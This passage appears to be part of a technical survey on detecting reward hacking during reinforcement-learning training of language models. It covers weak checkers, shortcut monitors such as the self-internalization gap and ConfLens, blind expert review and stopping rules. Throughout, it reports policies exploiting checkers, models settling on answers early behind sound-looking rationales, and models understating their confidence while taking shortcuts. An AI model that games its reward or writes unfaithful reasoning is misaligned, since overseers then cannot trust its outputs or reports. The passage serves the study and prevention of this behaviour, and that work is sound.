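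Stronger models' errors may be harder to catch because the models are more persuasive, but also because of which questions they get wrong. A strong model tends to fail on the hardest questions and on questions whose official answer is wrong, and in the latter case a rater is right to accept its answer. Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often raters catch errors, since Grok-4 and Qwen3 had nearly the same accuracy, yet raters caught far more of Qwen3's errors. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raters also caught about 80% of Llama4-Maverick's wrong answers, although the model was 90% accurate. The style and content of a justification seem to matter as well as the strength of the model that wrote it.

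Two training experiments are more reassuring. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from optimisation against a given reward model but did not over-optimise more. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-checker experiment in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had for the seven-billion-parameter policy, and the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel.

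The tasks may explain the different results. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubric specified what the checker should look for, so a more persuasive policy had less influence on what counted as correct. The raters in the study by Zhu and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether an answer was true, and they improved when they got outside information. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each factual claim in a justification, and another model added the findings to the text. On MMLU, this raised verifiability by 0.045 to 0.086 for the three smaller writers. Only rewriting the justifications in a clearer style helped much less for two of the three.

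A developer can prepare for a stronger policy by testing the checker on rationales from a model much more capable than the policy is at the start of training. If the checker wrongly accepts far more of these rationales, giving it sources will probably help for longer than choosing a checker slightly larger than the policy.

### Small specialists and cheaper large models

A small model trained for a narrow task can compete with one many times its size. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained models of 400 million parameters to choose the better of two responses, with a separate specialist for each type of task. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the specialist chose correctly 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a model with 70 billion parameters. Across all tasks, the specialists averaged 86.4% and the large model 91.0%. A single small model trained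 on all the tasks scored 75.6%.

The comparison favours the small models because they were given both responses together, whereas the standard test scores each response separately. The reasoning questions also covered mathematics and programming, where a checker needs few outside facts. As with Advani's small classifier, a high score could partly reflect cues that have little to do with the argument's validity. A specialist model of this size would be a reasonable candidate for CLARITY's consistency check, but it would be poorly suited to judging whether a legal rule exists unless it is given the statute along with the rationale.

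Cost is a weaker argument for small checkers than it used to be. Lin and colleagues describe large process reward models as prohibitively expensive, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

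Lin and colleagues sampled six answers to each of about 8,450 legal training questions, so one pass through the data requires about 50,700 verdicts. The verdicts would cost about $15,200 at 30 cents each, or about $20 at the later price. The real cost would be higher because a checker reads a long rationale as well as the question, but even ten times the later price would be about $200. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models cost more.

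A small checker still has advantages even as large models get cheaper. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and a developer can retrain it if it accepts empty answers. A large commercial model may know more medicine, but its owner decides when to update it, and the developer may have to repeat every test each time.

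## Watching for shortcuts while training runs

A checker that does well in every test before training can still fail during training, because the policy keeps changing while the checker stays fixed. The training reward won't show this failure. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against a weak and a strong checker, the training reward peaked at or just before the end of all four main runs. In the two runs with the weak checker, quality had peaked much earlier, as measured by a panel of stronger models.

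A developer therefore needs other warning signs. These range from ones that take a few lines of code to check to ones that take an expert's time, so it makes sense to track the easy ones constantly and use them to decide when to check the others.

### Length and skipped options

Software can count the tokens in every response and search each rationale for a separate verdict on each option. If responses keep getting shorter, or more rationales treat the options as a whole, while the reward rises, the model may be learning a shortcut. Lin and colleagues saw both changes when they removed stage 1 of CLARITY. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which responses shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO.

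Longer responses can be a bad sign too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training doubled a model's average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that discouraged padding achieved similar or better scores with 1,178 tokens, so the extra text added little.

But length can also change for reasons unrelated to the checker. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each response's effect on training by its number of tokens. If two correct responses have the same advantage, each token in a 100-token response gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token response, so training favours shorter correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that high accuracy therefore shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them, though it describes the effect as small in GRPO and larger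 in the related algorithm GSPO. The training questions may also have changed, as they do partway through CLARITY.

A developer can rule out some of these causes by measuring rationale length on a fixed set of held-out questions, grouped by how often the untrained policy answered them correctly. If option-by-option analysis disappears only from the easy questions, the policy may just be omitting analysis it doesn't need. If it disappears from the hard ones too, the policy has more likely learned that the checker favours short rationales.

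When a policy almost stops writing rationales, the developer can ask it to write them out and check whether they are sound. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, did this with a three-billion-parameter model that had learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing only the final equation. When told to explain its thinking, it solved 59% of 100 puzzles, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A model that had kept writing out its reasoning during training solved 98%, with two flaws. The unfamiliar instruction may account for part of the difference.

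Response length is a poor guide to the quality of the checker. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak checker and 2.8 times with their strong one. A change in length is therefore worth investigating but isn't enough reason to stop training.

### A stronger checker on a fixed sample

The next warning sign is that the training checker's score keeps rising while a stronger checker's score levels off or falls. The stronger checker must score the same responses against the same criteria without influencing training, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did on a fixed set of 300 questions.

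A gap between the two checkers' scores that is wide from the start and stays constant may only mean that the stronger checker is stricter. A single low score may be chance. If scores typically vary by 0.25 between questions, an average over 300 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, so a smaller fall could also be chance. Reusing the same questions narrows the margin, but waiting for several low scores in a row is still safer. A small gap doesn't rule out shortcuts, because both checkers may accept the same one.

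Developers have to compare responses from different points in training to find out what the policy has learned. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a rubric judge and dated the start of hacking with twelve combinations of thresholds. Each combination set a minimum reward gap, from 0.08 to 0.12 (the planted bonus was 0.5), and a minimum share of top-scoring responses containing the rewarded feature, from 15% to 30%. The estimated start fell between steps 91 and 95 for one bias towards particular words, but ranged from step 301 to step 443 for the bias towards a rigid structure. A shortcut that spreads gradually has no exact starting point, so a developer who wants a clean copy of the policy should go back to one saved well before the first alarm.

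The team also built an agent that looks for shortcuts in the training logs without access to the clean score. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, and then narrows down when it appeared. In six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, and it cost about five cents a run. A simpler monitor, which separately judged samples from 16 points in training, missed the shortcut in three of the six runs. Comparing only the first and last responses is also unreliable. In an early trial, an agent that did this dated a shortcut to step 631, the end of training, although it had emerged around step 116. All six runs contained a planted shortcut, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

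### Blind expert review

An expert can catch an invented article that both checkers accept. The developer gives the expert a mix of responses from early and late in training, and hides the training step, the reward and the checkers' verdicts. Responses with right answers and rationales that the training checker passed deserve the most attention, because training reinforces them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues used a similar procedure to test whether people could recognise the planted shortcuts. Five raters practised on separate examples, then marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 shuffled responses. Their agreement was 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and for every response at least three of the five chose the same label. But the raters were the study's authors and knew which feature to look for. Lawyers who don't know which errors to look for would probably agree less often,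 as the examiners of the Thai bar exam essay did.

More false rules or missing steps in the later responses would be a bad sign, but small samples make an increase hard to establish. Suppose an expert finds a false rule in 10 of 50 early responses and 18 of 50 late ones. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about −1 to 33 percentage points, so even this large a difference could be chance. Using the same questions for both groups would make the comparison more precise. The policy may also have started citing more law without becoming less accurate, so the expert should count false rules per citation as well as per response. An expert who applies current law to an old exam could mistake correct citations for errors.

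### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also introduced a measure that needs no second checker or expert. The self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can read the rubric. At each measurement, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. Software then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

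gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with access to the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without it.

In an invented example, an answer has three tokens. With the rubric, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.69 and −0.11, which average −0.34. For simplicity, the answer and these probabilities stay the same throughout training.

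| Point in training | Probabilities without the rubric | Average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | −1.11 | −0.77 |
| Middle | 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 | −0.46 | −0.12 |
| End | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 | −0.74 | −0.40 |

The gap is closest to zero in the middle of training, so that would be the best point to stop. After that, the policy moves away from the answers it would write if it had the rubric, even if its reward is still rising.

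This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. In the runs with the weak checker, the panel gave these answers average scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science throughout training. Even the untrained model scored higher with the rubric than any trained policy did without it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlation, since two measures that both rise early in training will correlate strongly even if they later diverge. With medical policies of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same step. With 32 billion, the gap peaked 75 steps before the reward.

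Those three policies lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward when stopped at the gap's peak, compared with 0.45–1.81% when stopped at the training reward's peak, so the benefit was small in these runs. Longer responses don't explain the results, because responses grew most with the weak checker, where the gap stalled or reversed.

The measure's main limitation is that it depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover. With the strong checker, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained medical model on most questions. CLARITY has no rubrics, so a developer would have to write some before using this measure.

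### Shortcuts that the text does not show

A policy may settle on an answer before it starts reasoning and then write a rationale that looks sound. The medical policy in *Med-RLVR* stated its answer first, which made this obvious, but another policy could settle on one just as early without stating it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConfLens to detect such cases from the policy's own probabilities.

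ConfLens cuts the rationale off after each step and adds the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer. It then records the probability *p* of every token that could come next and calculates

confidence = the sum over all tokens of p × ln p

ConfLens measures the policy's confidence as the negative of entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If four options are equally likely, confidence is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is −0.17. ConfLens plots confidence against progress through the rationale, and its score is the area under the curve. A high score means that the policy was confident early in the rationale. Asking the policy how confident it was gave unreliable results, because it often reported less confidence when it was taking a shortcut.

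Zhang and colleagues tested ConfLens on mathematics problems and on questions about what short programs do. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Explicit hint.** The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, which was the correct one.
- **Implicit hint.** They trained the policy on prompts that contained the answer without identifying it as such, for example as the question number.
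- **Reward bias.** They trained the policy with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they were divisible by 5 (mathematics) or contained a "2" (code).

A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or bias but failed without it. The table gives averages for three policies of three to four billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a random shortcut gets a higher score than a random sound response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, which judged only the text.

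| Task | Setting | ConfLens AUROC | ConfLens F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Explicit hint | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Implicit hint | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Reward bias | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Code | Explicit hint | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Code | Implicit hint | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Code | Reward bias | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

ConfLens did better than GPT-4o in every setting, but GPT-4o's prompt included the response and not the question, which made its task harder. Some of the shortcuts were also visible in the text. In one example, a policy correctly found that the answer was the sum of 1 and 15, then answered 15, which is divisible by 5.

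Zhang and colleagues attribute ConfLens's weaker results on code to the length of code answers. ConfLens uses only the next token, which gives little information about the rest of a long answer. It might have similar trouble with legal questions with several right options, if the next token covers only the first letter of an answer such as "AC". ConfLens was also less accurate when a policy was just beginning to use a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

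The team then tested whether ConfLens could help a reward model. Two eight-billion-parameter reward models scored a mixture of sound and shortcut responses. In mathematics, the share of accepted responses with right answers was 9.4 points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. In code, the gap was 7.15 points. When ConfLens flagged a response, the team added a one-sentence warning that the response was probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. The warning improved the faithfulness of accepted responses by 8.28% without reducing accuracy. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a percentage.

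Nobody trained a policy on these adjusted rewards, and a policy might learn to avoid the warning by committing later without reasoning any better. Gai and colleagues provide some reassurance. They rewarded policies for becoming confident gradually and found that flaws became rarer and accuracy improved, by 42 points on hard arithmetic puzzles.

ConfLens was also tested only on small policies and on shortcuts produced by planted hints or biased rewards, and a developer needs access to the policy's probabilities to use it. Gai and colleagues studied larger models without planted hints. They had two models of 32 billion parameters answer four sets of questions and used o3-mini to count the flaws in their reasoning. Rationales with early commitment had more flaws in all four sets, including questions from the American law school admission test (5.84 flaws per rationale against 4.36). The most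 common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, which a consistency checker can already detect.

A policy may also settle on its answer early without taking a shortcut, as when it recognises gonorrhoea at once and then explains the diagnosis. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. The models usually had their final answer from the beginning on exam questions that mostly required recall, but settled on it gradually on graduate-level science questions. This early commitment was stronger in larger models, so a developer should compare a policy's scores with its own earlier scores on the same hard questions.

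ConfLens can fail to detect a false rule. If a policy starts from the false premise that Article 147 entitles the seller to the price and reasons from it to option C, its confidence will rise gradually, as it would in sound reasoning.

### When to stop, and what to change

| What the developer sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| Length or early commitment changes, but the stronger checker's score is still rising | Continue training and read more responses |
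| The stronger checker's score or the self-internalization gap falls several times in a row | Stop and go back to the policy from around the peak |
| The training checker passes more and more rationales that the stronger one rejects on the same criteria | Replace the training checker or give it sources |
| Both checkers' scores rise, but experts rate the later responses worse | Look for missing criteria |

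The quiz and the repeat can show whether the training checker needs facts or a larger model. When experts disagree with both checkers, the developer should review the rubric before paying for a larger checker. If the experts keep finding false rules and the rubric has no general penalty for them, the developer should add one. If the rubric already has that penalty and both checkers missed the error, the developer should give the checkers the statute.

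If the policy commits to an answer early more often on hard questions, the developer can shuffle the options or remove possible clues to the answer from the prompt. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the policy had relied on the option order or the clues, and the developer would need to change the training questions.

A developer can't simply reuse the stopping step from an earlier run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that when hacking takes over in coding tasks varies substantially between training set-ups, and even between repeated runs of the same set-up. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range for when hacking is likely to start. They used it to find task orders that let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over.
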